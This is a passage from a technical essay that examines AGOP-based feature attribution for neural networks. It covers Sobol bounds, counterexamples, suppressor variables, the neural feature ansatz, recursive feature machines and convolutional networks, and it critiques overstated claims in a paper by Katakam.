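A feature with a large diagonal entry may still have a tiny effect, because the entry only sets an upper bound on the effect. Suppose we add $0.1 \sin(100 x_4)$ to the four-feature model. Like the faster ripple in the previous section, this gives $x_4$ a diagonal entry of 50, by far the largest. But the term has a variance of only 0.005, and the total Sobol index of $x_4$ is about 0.001. The upper bound on that index is about 10, which is useless because an index can't exceed 1.

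For standard normal features, an exact formula shows where the excess comes from. The effect of a feature can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using Hermite polynomials, whose variances add up. Let $V_{jk}$ be the output variance from terms of degree $k$ in feature $j$. Then

$$S_j^{\text{tot}} \, \text{Var}(f) = \sum_{k \ge 1} V_{jk}, \qquad M_{jj} = \sum_{k \ge 1} k \, V_{jk}.$$

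Lüthen and colleagues give a version of the second formula for other distributions. The diagonal entry counts linear effects once, quadratic effects twice and cubic effects three times. A fast ripple consists almost entirely of terms of very high degree, so the entry counts it many times.

The formula distinguishes $2x_1 + x_2 x_3$ from $2x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_3^2/2$, two models with the same AGOP matrix. Both have an output variance of 5, so the bound on the index of $x_2$ is 0.2 in both. The index equals this bound in the first model, where $x_2$ enters linearly, but is 0.1 in the second, where $x_2$ enters as a square and its diagonal entry is twice the variance it contributes.

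Rankings can go wrong in the same way. Sobol’ and Kucherenko constructed a counterexample with four features spread evenly between 0 and 1:

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \big(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) + 50 \big(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^5.$$

| Feature | Total Sobol index | Diagonal entry | Bound | Weighted bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.289 | 1.22 | 0.354 | 0.289 |
| $x_2$ | 0.289 | 3.26 | 0.938 | 0.383 |
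| $x_3$ | 0.237 | 1.00 | 0.288 | 0.237 |
| $x_4$ | 0.237 | 1.00 | 0.288 | 0.237 |

The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally important, but the diagonal entry of $x_2$ is larger than the other three combined because the fifth power makes the output very steep when $x_2$ is near 0 or 1.

The diagonal entries can rank features correctly even when the effects are nonlinear. For features on the unit interval, the ratio of the diagonal entry to the variance a feature causes is 12 if its effect is linear. In the g-function, a standard test case built from absolute values, the ratio is 48 for every feature, so the diagonal entries and the variances give the same ranking. The ranking becomes unreliable when some features have much rougher effects than others.

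The last column of the table uses a refinement that Kucherenko and Iooss describe. It gives less weight to slopes near the ends of the range:

$$S_j^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{1}{2\, \text{Var}(f)} \, \mathbb{E}\left[ x_j (1 - x_j) \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \right)^2 \right].$$

A steep slope near the end of the range separates only a few inputs from the rest, so it adds little variance. The weighted bound is exact for $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, and for $x_2$ weighting lowers the bound from 0.938 to 0.383. *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024) constructs such weights for many other distributions, including heavy-tailed ones for which the unweighted bound does not exist. An AGOP implementation could apply these weights with almost no extra computation, by multiplying each squared derivative by a number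 that depends on the feature's value.

There is also a floor. Kucherenko and Iooss report a lower bound on the total index that uses the mean derivative $\bar{g}_j$. For standard normal features, the two bounds together are

$$\frac{\bar{g}_j^2}{\text{Var}(f)} \le S_j^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{M_{jj}}{\text{Var}(f)}.$$

The diagonal entry is the squared mean derivative plus the variance of the derivative, so the floor and ceiling differ by $\text{Var}(g_j)/\text{Var}(f)$. For $x_1$ in the four-feature model, both are 0.8, so they determine the effect exactly. For $x_2$ they are 0 and 0.2, and for the ripple they are 0 and 10. A large entry therefore proves a large effect if it comes mainly from a consistent slope, which can be checked with the mean gradient.

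### When a small entry misleads

A small diagonal entry is better evidence about a feature's importance than a large one. Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues (2026) state in *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* that, under mild conditions, a model doesn't depend on a feature if the mean squared derivative with respect to that feature is zero. However, real data can break those conditions.

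An important feature can have a diagonal entry of zero if there is a gap in its range. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss give the example of a feature that takes values between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, but never between 1 and 2. A function can equal 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one, and rise only in the gap. Its derivative is then zero at every possible input, although the feature completely determines the output. No Poincaré constant exists for such a feature.

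Yes-or-no features are an extreme case because they take only two values, with nothing in between. They are common in tables. For example, the Adult Income dataset had 104 features after Katakam converted its categories into yes-or-no columns. A network's output can be nearly flat around 0 and around 1 and still differ greatly between the two. For these columns, it is safer to switch the value and measure the change in the output directly.

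A finite sample can miss a steep step even when the feature's distribution has no gap. For example, $\text{ReLU}(1000x) - \text{ReLU}(1000x - 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.001. If $x$ is standard normal, the true mean squared derivative is about 399, but only about one input in 2,500 lands on the slope. A sample of 1,000 inputs has a 67% chance of containing none of these, which makes the estimated entry zero. If exactly one input lands there, the estimate is 1,000. Comparing the diagonals from two halves of the data would sometimes reveal this problem, but not when both halves miss the step.

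For classifiers, a diagonal entry also depends on which output we differentiate. Katakam uses the logit of the predicted class, which is the largest logit. The bound therefore applies to the variance of the largest logit, and a feature can change the predicted class without changing the largest logit's value. Suppose two classes have logits $-\text{ReLU}(-x)$ and $-\text{ReLU}(x)$. The model predicts the first class when $x$ is positive and the second when $x$ is negative, but the largest logit is always 0. The diagonal entry for $x$ is therefore 0, even though $x$ alone determines the prediction. Subtracting the mean of the two logits before differentiating raises the entry to 1/4, and differentiating the log-odds instead raises it to 1. A small entry therefore justifies dismissing a feature only if the output we differentiate reflects the choice between classes.

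### Earlier uses of the matrix

Sensitivity analysts have also used the full matrix. The active subspace method starts from $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f \nabla f^\top]$, computes its eigenvectors, and keeps the few with large eigenvalues. If the remaining eigenvalues are small, a function of those few directions can stand in for the whole model. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, turned the result into a score for each feature, the activity score:

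$$\alpha_j = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lambda_k \, v_{jk}^2,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the $k$-th eigenvalue, $v_{jk}$ is the $j$-th component of its eigenvector, and $m$ is the number of directions kept. With all directions the activity score is the diagonal entry $M_{jj}$, and with fewer it can only be smaller. For the function $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ from the previous section, keeping just the top direction gives each feature 3/8, compared with a diagonal entry of 1/2. On the models that Constantine and Diaz tested, the scores ranked the inputs consistently with the standard measures.

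Katakam builds the truncated matrix in AGOP-IxG the same way, keeping only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed 1% of the largest, so its diagonal entries are activity scores. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) proposes a variant that might help with ripples. It replaces the derivatives with finite differences, which compare the output at two separate points. Over a step of length 1, the ripple $0.1 \sin(100 x_4)$ changes the output by at most 0.2, so its squared slope over that step is at most 0.04, whereas its squared derivative averages 50.

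Statisticians also study this matrix, which they call the expected gradient outer product. In their work $f$ is usually the unknown true relationship between features and target, which they have to estimate from data. *TrIM* (2024), for example, uses an estimator from Trivedi and colleagues to find the directions along which the true function varies. *Discriminative Learning of Similarity and Group Equivariant Representations* (2018) proves that such an estimate approaches the true matrix as the amount of data grows, and *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct* (2020) does the same for problems with several classes. Kpotufe and colleagues (2016) used estimated average derivatives to rescale features before nearest-neighbour prediction, much as recursive feature machines later rescaled inputs with the AGOP.

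These theorems give little support to attribution for images. The 2018 theorem requires the estimator to average over neighbourhoods of radius at least $(\log^2(n/\delta)/n)^{1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of data points, $d$ is the number of features and $\delta$ sets the probability of failure. With a million points, 20 features and $\delta = 0.05$, the minimum radius is about 0.66, and it approaches 1 as the number of features grows. The theorems also concern the true relationship, while an attribution describes a trained model. If the model has learned the wrong relationship, its AGOP matrix will reflect that mistake.

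Neural network researchers have also used the diagonal. In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared methods for ranking the inputs of neural networks used in ecology. One method summed the squared partial derivatives over the data, and dividing that sum by the number of data points gives $\text{diag}(M)$. The R package NeuralSens reports mean squared sensitivities of the same kind.

Recent AGOP papers differ in how much of this history they mention. Hui and colleagues describe the AGOP as a sample version of a matrix already used for dimension reduction and sensitivity analysis. Beaglehole and colleagues call the diagonal a known, theoretically grounded way to select features. Katakam credits the matrix to research on feature learning, and the image paper's 15 references include neither the sensitivity literature nor the earlier statistical work.

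AGOP-Global is therefore the derivative-based sensitivity measure with a classifier's logit as the output. Katakam can claim only two things as new: testing the measure against pixel masks, and multiplying one input's gradient by the root of the diagonal, as AGOP-Weighted does. The Sobol bound, the lower bound and the counterexamples for the derivative-based measure also apply to AGOP-Global, which is useful to anyone who wants to apply the method.

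### Correlated features

The guarantees above assume independent features, but most real features are dependent. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and income rises with education. Heredia (2026), in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions*, extends the bound to groups of features. Features within a group may depend on each other, but the groups must be mutually independent. In its simplest form, the bound for a group uses the sum of its members' diagonal entries. This bound limits the effect of the group but not of any single member. The result is of little use for images because a photograph rarely contains independent groups of pixels.

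When features are correlated, models with identical predictions can also have different diagonals. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value. Then $x_1$, $x_2$, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ are four ways to compute the same output, and their diagonals are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.25, 0.25) and (100, 81). A zero entry here means that the model doesn't use that feature, even though the feature alone is enough to compute the output.

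Diagonal entries can be very small when a model relies equally on many features that carry the same information. If 100 pixels in a patch always have the same brightness and the model uses their average, each pixel has a derivative of 0.01 and a diagonal entry of 0.0001. If the model instead used only one of these pixels, that pixel's entry would be 1. The full matrix is less misleading because the patch's diagonal and off-diagonal entries add up to 1 in both cases. This sum is the squared change in the output per unit change in the brightness of the whole patch.

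A harder case is a suppressor variable, a feature that improves a prediction although it is unrelated to the target. For example, one microphone records a voice plus the hum of a fan, $x_1 = s + n$, and a second, next to the fan, records only the hum, $x_2 = n$. The voice $s$ and the hum $n$ are independent, each with variance 1. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the voice perfectly.

This model has the gradient (1, −1) everywhere, so

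$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two microphones get equal diagonal entries, although the second recorded none of the voice. If we standardise the features, the entries become 2 and 1, because $x_1$ has twice the variance of $x_2$. The ratio of the standardised entries approaches 1 as the hum gets louder. With a hum of variance 9, they are 10 and 9.

Haufe and colleagues raised this problem in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings, where a sensor can receive a large weight only because it helps cancel noise. In 2023 Wilming and colleagues analyzed a similar two-feature classification problem and found that most of the popular attribution methods they studied gave the suppressor a non-zero score. They regard such a score as a false positive. It would mislead someone who wanted to know where the voice is audible or which brain region responds to a stimulus.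 Clark, Wilming and Haufe designed the XAI-TRIS image benchmark to measure false positives of this kind.

The other view is that the score correctly describes the model. With both microphones, the error is zero. Without the second, the best guess at the voice is $x_1/2$, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Anyone deciding which microphone to maintain needs to know that the model relies on both. Hui and colleagues discuss the same function, $x_1 - x_2$, without the correlated noise, and point out that moving both features by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. A change in the fan's hum moves both features equally, and the model works because its output does not respond to that change. The full matrix shows this, since $z^\top M z = 0$ for $z = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, but the diagonal does not.

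The data alone can't settle which view is right. By itself, $x_2$ carries no information about the target, which is the usual reason for calling it irrelevant. The same is true of each input in an XOR problem, where the class is 1 if exactly one of two random bits is 1, yet nobody would call either bit irrelevant. The two cases differ in how the data were generated, since the bits determine the class but the hum has no part in producing the voice. A model's gradients contain no information about how the data were generated, so no score computed from them alone can separate the two cases.

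For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction that uses the data as well. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. In the example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the suppressor gets a score of zero. For a linear model these products are the covariances between each feature and the output. They are easy to compute for any model and useful to report next to $\text{diag}(M)$: a feature with a large diagonal entry and almost no covariance with the output may be a suppressor. It may also be part of an interaction such as XOR, for which the covariances are zero too, so the combination is a reason to look more closely at the feature and not a reason to discard it.

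## How AGOP relates to the way networks learn features

The results so far hold for any function with a gradient. AGOP became popular in machine learning because of a conjecture specific to neural networks, which relates the matrix to their weights. Katakam argues from this conjecture that AGOP is "not merely one post-hoc tool among many". That argument depends on how strong the evidence for the conjecture is and whether the conjecture implies anything about attribution.

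### The neural feature ansatz

The first layer of a fully connected network multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W$ and passes the result, $h = Wx$, through a nonlinear function. Each row of $W$ belongs to one hidden unit and each column to one input feature. The neural feature matrix is $W^\top W$. If the input moves by a step $z$, the squared length of the resulting move in $h$ is

$$\|Wz\|^2 = z^\top W^\top W z,$$

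so the matrix shows which directions the layer amplifies. For example, two hidden units that compute $3x_1 + x_2$ and $4x_1$ give

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A unit step in $x_1$ moves the hidden layer by a distance of 5, and a unit step in $x_2$ moves it by 1. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights in one feature's column.

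The AGOP matrix $M$ gives the corresponding quantity for the output, since $z^\top M z$ is the mean squared slope of the output along $z$. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that in a trained network the two matrices are proportional, up to a power:

$$W^\top W \propto M^\alpha.$$

An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues stated this one in 2022 without an exponent, which amounts to $\alpha = 1$. According to Tansley and colleagues, the 2024 version in *Science* proposed $\alpha = 1/2$. The ansatz also applies to deeper layers, using gradients with respect to each layer's own input. If it is true, each layer most strongly amplifies the input directions to which the final output is most sensitive.

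Part of the agreement is automatic. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, point out that the chain rule puts $W$ into both matrices. Let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $h$ at the $i$-th input. Then $g_i = W^\top \delta_i$, and therefore

$$M = W^\top K W, \qquad K = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \delta_i \delta_i^\top.$$

If $K$ were the identity matrix, $M$ would equal $W^\top W$. In trained networks, $K$ can be far from the identity. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on a sum of products of neighbouring features and found a similarity of 0.93 between $M$ and $W^\top W$. When they replaced $K$ with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the similarity fell to 0.53. So the shared factor $W$ produces much of the similarity by itself, and training adds the rest by aligning $W$ with $K$.

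Gradient descent tends to cause this alignment. For a network with one output, each training step adds multiples of the products $\delta_i x_i^\top$ to $W$, so the changes in the weights are built from the same vectors $\delta_i$ that make up $K$. Beaglehole and colleagues measured the match using only the changes in the weights since the start of training, and found that it was close to its maximum early on. The match for the full weights takes longer to reach this level, because the changes must first become larger than the random initial weights. Large initial weights delay or prevent this. Beaglehole and colleagues also proved that the alignment appears at the start of training in certain high-dimensional settings, such as when the data are uniformly distributed on a sphere.

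### The evidence from trained networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median Pearson correlation between a layer's neural feature matrix and its AGOP was above 0.85. For four tasks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the correlations in the first layer ranged from 0.970 for neckties to 0.998 for smiling. The correlations were lower in deeper layers. In a network that recognised rosy cheeks, the correlation was 0.99 in the first layer and above 0.78 in the others.

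Two choices in the tabular experiments increased the agreement: the researchers started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the starting weights before computing the neural feature matrix. This is reasonable for a theory about what training adds, but someone inspecting a finished network has only the final weights. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues report results with ordinary starting values and no subtraction in *FACT*, a later version of their paper on the Features at Convergence Theorem. The first-layer correlation with the square root of the AGOP was 0.909 on MNIST's handwritten digits and between 0.722 and 0.793 on CIFAR-10's small photographs.

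Even a very high correlation does not guarantee that the two matrices rank the features in the same order. For example, two matrices with diagonals (10, 2, 1) and (10, 1, 2) and zeros elsewhere have a correlation of 0.99 because the large entry dominates, but they rank the second and third features in opposite order.

### What Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved

Katakam writes that Radhakrishnan and colleagues "proved the NFA for fully-connected networks trained with gradient descent". The 2022 paper proves it only for the settings below, all of which concern the first layer. That layer starts at zero in every setting except the last.

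| Activation | Training steps | Depth | Later layers | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any number | Any | Fixed | One |
| Any | One | Any | Fixed | Any number |
| Linear | Any number | Two layers | Fixed, random | Any number |
| Linear | Two | Two layers | Trained from random values | Any number |
| ReLU | Any number | Any | Fixed, random | Any number |

The one-step case shows why the proofs don't extend easily. Write the network as $f(x) = g(Wx)$, with squared error as the loss. When $W = 0$, every input produces the same hidden values, so the gradient of $g$ is the same vector $u$ for all of them. After one step,

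$$W = \eta \, u v^\top, \qquad v = \sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - g(0)\big) x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $y_i$ is the target. The neural feature matrix is then a multiple of $vv^\top$. Every input gradient is a multiple of $v$, so the AGOP is a multiple of $vv^\top$ as well. The two matrices match because the layer has learned only one direction. From the second step on, the gradients of $g$ differ between inputs and the argument breaks down. With a single training example it survives, because every step adds a multiple of the same input.

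The last row of the table comes from a different kind of theorem, which assumes Gaussian inputs and averages over infinitely wide networks whose later layers are random. It also assumes that the weights behave like fresh random draws when one computes gradients. Under these conditions, the average of $K$ is a multiple of the identity, and the ansatz follows for any first-layer weights, trained or untrained. The paper extends the result to deeper layers by assuming that training proceeds one layer at a time.

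Katakam's "proved" is too strong. None of the five results covers ordinary training, in which all the layers change together, over many steps and many examples, from random non-zero weights. Radhakrishnan and colleagues themselves "posit" the ansatz and present the proofs as supporting evidence. In the abstract of the *Science* version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, they likewise claim "empirical evidence" for several architectures, and the UC San Diego news page quotes them as saying that their work explains "at least some" of how networks select what to attend to.

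### Recursive feature machines

If networks learn features through the AGOP, then computing the AGOP directly should give other models the same ability. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this with kernel machines, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples. An ordinary kernel machine measures similarity in a fixed way and cannot learn that some features are irrelevant. The recursive feature machine (RFM) adds a matrix $M$ that it updates in a loop:

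1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, so that all features count equally.
2. Fit the predictor $f(x) = \sum_i a_i K_M(x, x_i)$ to the training labels by solving a linear system for the coefficients $a_i$. The similarity is $K_M(x, z) = \exp(-\gamma \|x - z\|_M)$, where $\|x - z\|_M^2 = (x - z)^\top M (x - z)$ and $\gamma$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance.
3. Compute the gradient of this predictor at every training input and average the outer products. The result is the new $M$.
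4. Return to step 2 with the new $M$, and stop after a chosen number of rounds.

Suppose the loop produces a diagonal matrix with entries (4, 1, 1, 0). Two inputs that differ only in $x_4$ are then at distance zero, so the model gives them the same output. A difference in $x_1$ counts twice as much as an equal difference in $x_2$.

On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs averaged 85.37% accuracy, compared with 83.76% for the same kernel without feature learning, 81.96% for random forests and 79.37% for neural networks. The AGOP thus adds about 1.6 percentage points, and the rest of the lead over neural networks comes from the kernel. On 12 CelebA tasks, the top eigenvector of the RFM's matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a neural network's first layer, although the RFM used neither a network nor backpropagation.

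The match between RFMs and neural networks has limits. Pasternak compared them on modular arithmetic, such as addition where the result wraps around at 61. RFMs did much worse than neural networks when the training labels contained errors, when some kinds of example were much more common than others, or when the numbers were encoded in a complicated way. Changing the training labels closed much of the gap. The RFM loop can also work with a matrix other than the AGOP. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used a matrix of their own and obtained 85.22% on 120 tabular datasets, against 85.10% with the AGOP.

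Researchers also train RFMs on the internal activations of language models and use the leading AGOP eigenvectors to detect or steer concepts, as in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026).

The RFM has an advantage over a neural network for attribution. If the loop converges, the matrix the model uses to measure distance equals the AGOP of the fitted predictor. The diagonal then shows both how much the output responds to each feature and how much weight the model gives it. xRFM's importance scores come from such models. In a neural network, the match between weights and sensitivity is only approximate and sometimes fails.

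### The exponent and the ranking of features

Tansley and colleagues proved in 2025 that the exponent depends on depth. For a network of $L$ linear layers,

$$W_1^\top W_1 = M^{1/L}.$$

A network with one feature and one unit per layer shows why. If each of the $L$ layers multiplies by the same weight $w$, the slope of the output is $w^L$ and the AGOP is $w^{2L}$. The neural feature matrix is $w^2$, which is the AGOP raised to the power $1/L$. If the later layers are fixed instead, the slope is a constant times $w$, so the AGOP is proportional to $w^2$ and the exponent is 1, as in the 2022 proofs.

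The theorem assumes continuous-time gradient descent and balanced starting weights, meaning that neighbouring layers satisfy $W_l W_l^\top = W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the layers approach balance exponentially from any starting point. In an experiment with five linear layers followed by a ReLU, the cosine similarity between the two sides rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards. Such scores can therefore be high even when the network has learned nothing. A fifth root brings eigenvalues closer together, so both matrices probably resembled a multiple of the identity before training.

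An exponent below 1 can change the ranking of the features. Consider a linear model with the two outputs $5x_1$ and $6x_2 + 6x_3$. Summed over both outputs, the AGOP is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 36 & 36 \\ 0 & 36 & 36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4.24 & 4.24 \\ 0 & 4.24 & 4.24 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A balanced two-layer network that computes this model has $M^{1/2}$ as its neural feature matrix, so it satisfies the ansatz exactly. Yet $x_1$ ranks last in $\text{diag}(M)$ and first in $\text{diag}(M^{1/2})$. Taking a power keeps the eigenvectors and the order of their eigenvalues, but each diagonal entry is a weighted sum of eigenvalues, so the order of the diagonal entries can change. The rankings always agree if $\alpha = 1$, there are only two features, the off-diagonal entries of $M$ are zero, or all the gradients lie along a single direction,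 as in a linear network with one output.

### A network that violates the ansatz

Tansley and colleagues use the function $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ from the earlier example as a counterexample for nonlinear networks. A network with two hidden units computes it exactly with $W$ equal to the identity, so $W^\top W$ is also the identity. The AGOP matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. Its eigenvalues, 3/4 and 1/4, stay unequal when raised to any power, while those of the identity are equal, so no exponent makes the two matrices proportional. Only the off-diagonal entries conflict, however. Both diagonals give the two features equal scores, so a method that uses only $\text{diag}(M)$ is unaffected. The Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices is exactly 1, because it ignores a constant added to all entries, so the measure behind the 121-task result cannot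 detect this violation.

The same function also shows that weights are less reliable evidence than gradients. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function and its AGOP unchanged, but changes the diagonal of $W^\top W$ from (1, 1) to (100, 1). Weight decay discourages such uneven scaling, but a network trained without it may keep some. Tansley and colleagues add a third unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero, which makes the ansatz hold exactly with $\alpha = 1$. Whether the ansatz holds can thus depend on parts of the network that have no effect on its predictions.

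### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera and colleagues looked for a formula for the neural feature matrix that they could derive instead of conjecture. They assume weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and a network whose training has converged, so that the gradient of the total loss with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\lambda W + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i x_i^\top = 0,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the gradient of the $i$-th example's loss $\ell_i$ with respect to $Wx_i$. Multiplying from the left by $W^\top$ turns $\varepsilon_i$ into the gradient with respect to the input, by the chain rule, and gives

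$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^n (\nabla_x \ell_i) \, x_i^\top.$$

The Features at Convergence Theorem applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and its formula needs no exponent. On the full MNIST training set, the right-hand side of the formula had a correlation of 0.999 with the first layer's neural feature matrix, against 0.909 for the square root of the AGOP. On CIFAR-10 the formula's correlation was 0.830 or 0.896, depending on the weight decay, and the AGOP's was again lower. With only 1,000 MNIST examples, the AGOP correlated slightly better (0.899 against 0.890) because the networks had converged only approximately. The formula correlates poorly with the weights during most of training and matches them only near the end.

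The diagonal of the theorem's matrix has a familiar form. For the first layer, the entry for feature $j$ is

$$-\frac{1}{n\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_j},$$

which is gradient times input, applied to the loss instead of a logit and averaged over the training set. So the formula that describes the first-layer weights exactly corresponds to a different attribution method from $\text{diag}(M)$.

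Usually the two matrices are similar, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues give a partial explanation of why, for a class of kernel machines. They also constructed a case in which they have almost nothing in common. The target is

$$y = \tau x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4.$$

The input is (1, 1, 0, 0) with probability $1 - p$; otherwise each feature is 0, 1 or 2 at random. In the experiment $\tau$ was 0.02 and $p$ was $10^{-5}$, so about one input in 100,000 differed from (1, 1, 0, 0).

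Suppose the network has learned the target. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $\tau x_2$, which equals 0.02 at the common input. The derivative with respect to $x_3$ is $x_4$, which is zero there. On the rare inputs the mean of $x_4^2$ is $(0 + 1 + 4)/3 = 5/3$. Therefore

$$M_{11} = M_{22} \approx 0.02^2 = 4.0 \times 10^{-4}, \qquad M_{33} = M_{44} = 10^{-5} \times \tfrac{5}{3} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-5}.$$

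The AGOP scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ about 24 times as high as $x_3$ and $x_4$, but the weights on $x_3$ and $x_4$ are larger. The hidden units square their inputs, and weight decay keeps all weights as small as the function allows, so $x_3x_4$, which has coefficient 1, needs larger weights than $x_1x_2$, which has coefficient 0.02. In a network that fitted the target exactly with the smallest possible weights, the diagonal of $W^\top W$ would be about (0.06, 0.06, 0.79, 0.79). In the trained network, the neural feature matrix's cosine similarity with the AGOP was below 0.068, while its similarity with the theorem's formula reached 0.994.

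Boix-Adsera and colleagues present this as a failure of the ansatz, but it also raises a question about attribution. More than 99.9% of the variance of $y$ comes from $x_3 x_4$, because $x_1 x_2$ is almost always 1. By that standard, the weights rank the features correctly and the AGOP does not. The Sobol bound doesn't apply here, because the features are dependent and discrete. But the usual prediction of 0.02 comes entirely from $x_1$ and $x_2$, so an explanation of a typical case should name them. Someone worried about rare inputs should compute the AGOP on those inputs separately.

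### A different theory from 2026

Theorists have not settled on the AGOP as the account of feature learning. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, derive a different matrix by studying layers that start with very small weights and learn one after the other. For the first layer, with labels $y_i$ shifted to have mean zero, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n y_i \, x_i x_i^\top.$$

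The layer learns the direction of $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, which captures linear effects, and the eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest absolute eigenvalues. $C$ is computed from labels and inputs, without gradients. When classifying CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles, a procedure based on $C$ outperformed layer-by-layer gradient descent when data and training time were limited.

The matrix $C$ differs between the four-feature model and the version without an interaction, while the AGOP is the same for both. If the labels are $2x_1 + x_2 x_3$, the linear part is (2, 0, 0, 0), and the only non-zero entry of $C$ is a 1 for the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$. If the labels are $2x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_3^2/2$, the linear part is the same, but $C$ has the diagonal (0, 1, 1, 0) and zeros elsewhere.

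### Convolutional networks

Katakam tests the image methods on convolutional networks, where the conjecture takes another form. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, therefore take the gradient with respect to each patch, the small window that a filter covers. They sum the outer products over all positions as well as all images:

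$$W^\top W \propto \sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{u} \big(\nabla_{x_i[u]} f\big) \big(\nabla_{x_i[u]} f\big)^\top,$$

where $x_i[u]$ is the patch at position $u$ of image $i$ and each row of $W$ is one filter. For 3 by 3 filters and three colour channels, both sides are 27 by 27 matrices, however large the image is.

The evidence for this version is strong. The correlation was above 0.9 in every convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGG13, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and in most other cases that Beaglehole and colleagues tested. Larger patches lowered it slightly. The proof again covers one step of gradient descent from zero weights and assumes that the output initially responds equally to every patch. Katakam's statement that this work "extended the result to convolutional networks" is accurate only if "the result" means the conjecture and not a proof.

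The patch AGOP sums over positions in the image, so it cannot serve as a saliency map. Its diagonal has one entry for each colour at each position within the patch. It could therefore show, for example, that the layer gives more weight to the centre of a patch than to its corners, but not which part of the image matters. Consider a grey image and a filter that covers a single pixel, with weight $w$. Suppose the later layers use only the pixel in the top left corner and multiply it by 3. The pixel-level $\text{diag}(M)$ is then $9w^2$ for that pixel and zero everywhere else, which correctly identifies the pixel the network uses. The patch AGOP is the single number $9w^2$, and the neural feature matrix is the single number $w^2$. They are proportional, as two single numbers always are, but neither contains the pixel's location, because that information is in the later layers.

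Beaglehole and colleagues make pictures from the patch matrix by multiplying each patch of an image by the matrix's square root and plotting the length of the result. The pictures emphasise objects and their edges, and the researchers contrast them with saliency maps, which use the gradient over one entire image. The pictures show where an image contains patterns that a layer amplifies, but many of those places may not affect which class the network predicts.

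### Does the theory support attribution?

Katakam argues for AGOP on the grounds that other attribution methods treat the network as a black box, whereas the AGOP governs how the network learned. But $\text{diag}(M)$ is computed from the gradients of the trained model, just as the absolute gradient and Integrated Gradients are. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same $\text{diag}(M)$, even if one satisfies the ansatz and the other violates it or satisfies it only with a different exponent. As an attribution, $\text{diag}(M)$ measures the mean squared sensitivity of the output, with the guarantees and weaknesses known from sensitivity analysis.

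When the ansatz holds with an exponent of 1 in a fully connected network, ranking the features by their first-layer weights gives the same order as ranking them by $\text{diag}(M)$. The ranking is then more interesting to a theorist because it also shows what the network learned to amplify, but it is no more accurate as a description of which features the output depends on. With other exponents the two orders can differ, and in a convolutional network the first-layer weights don't provide a ranking of pixel positions.

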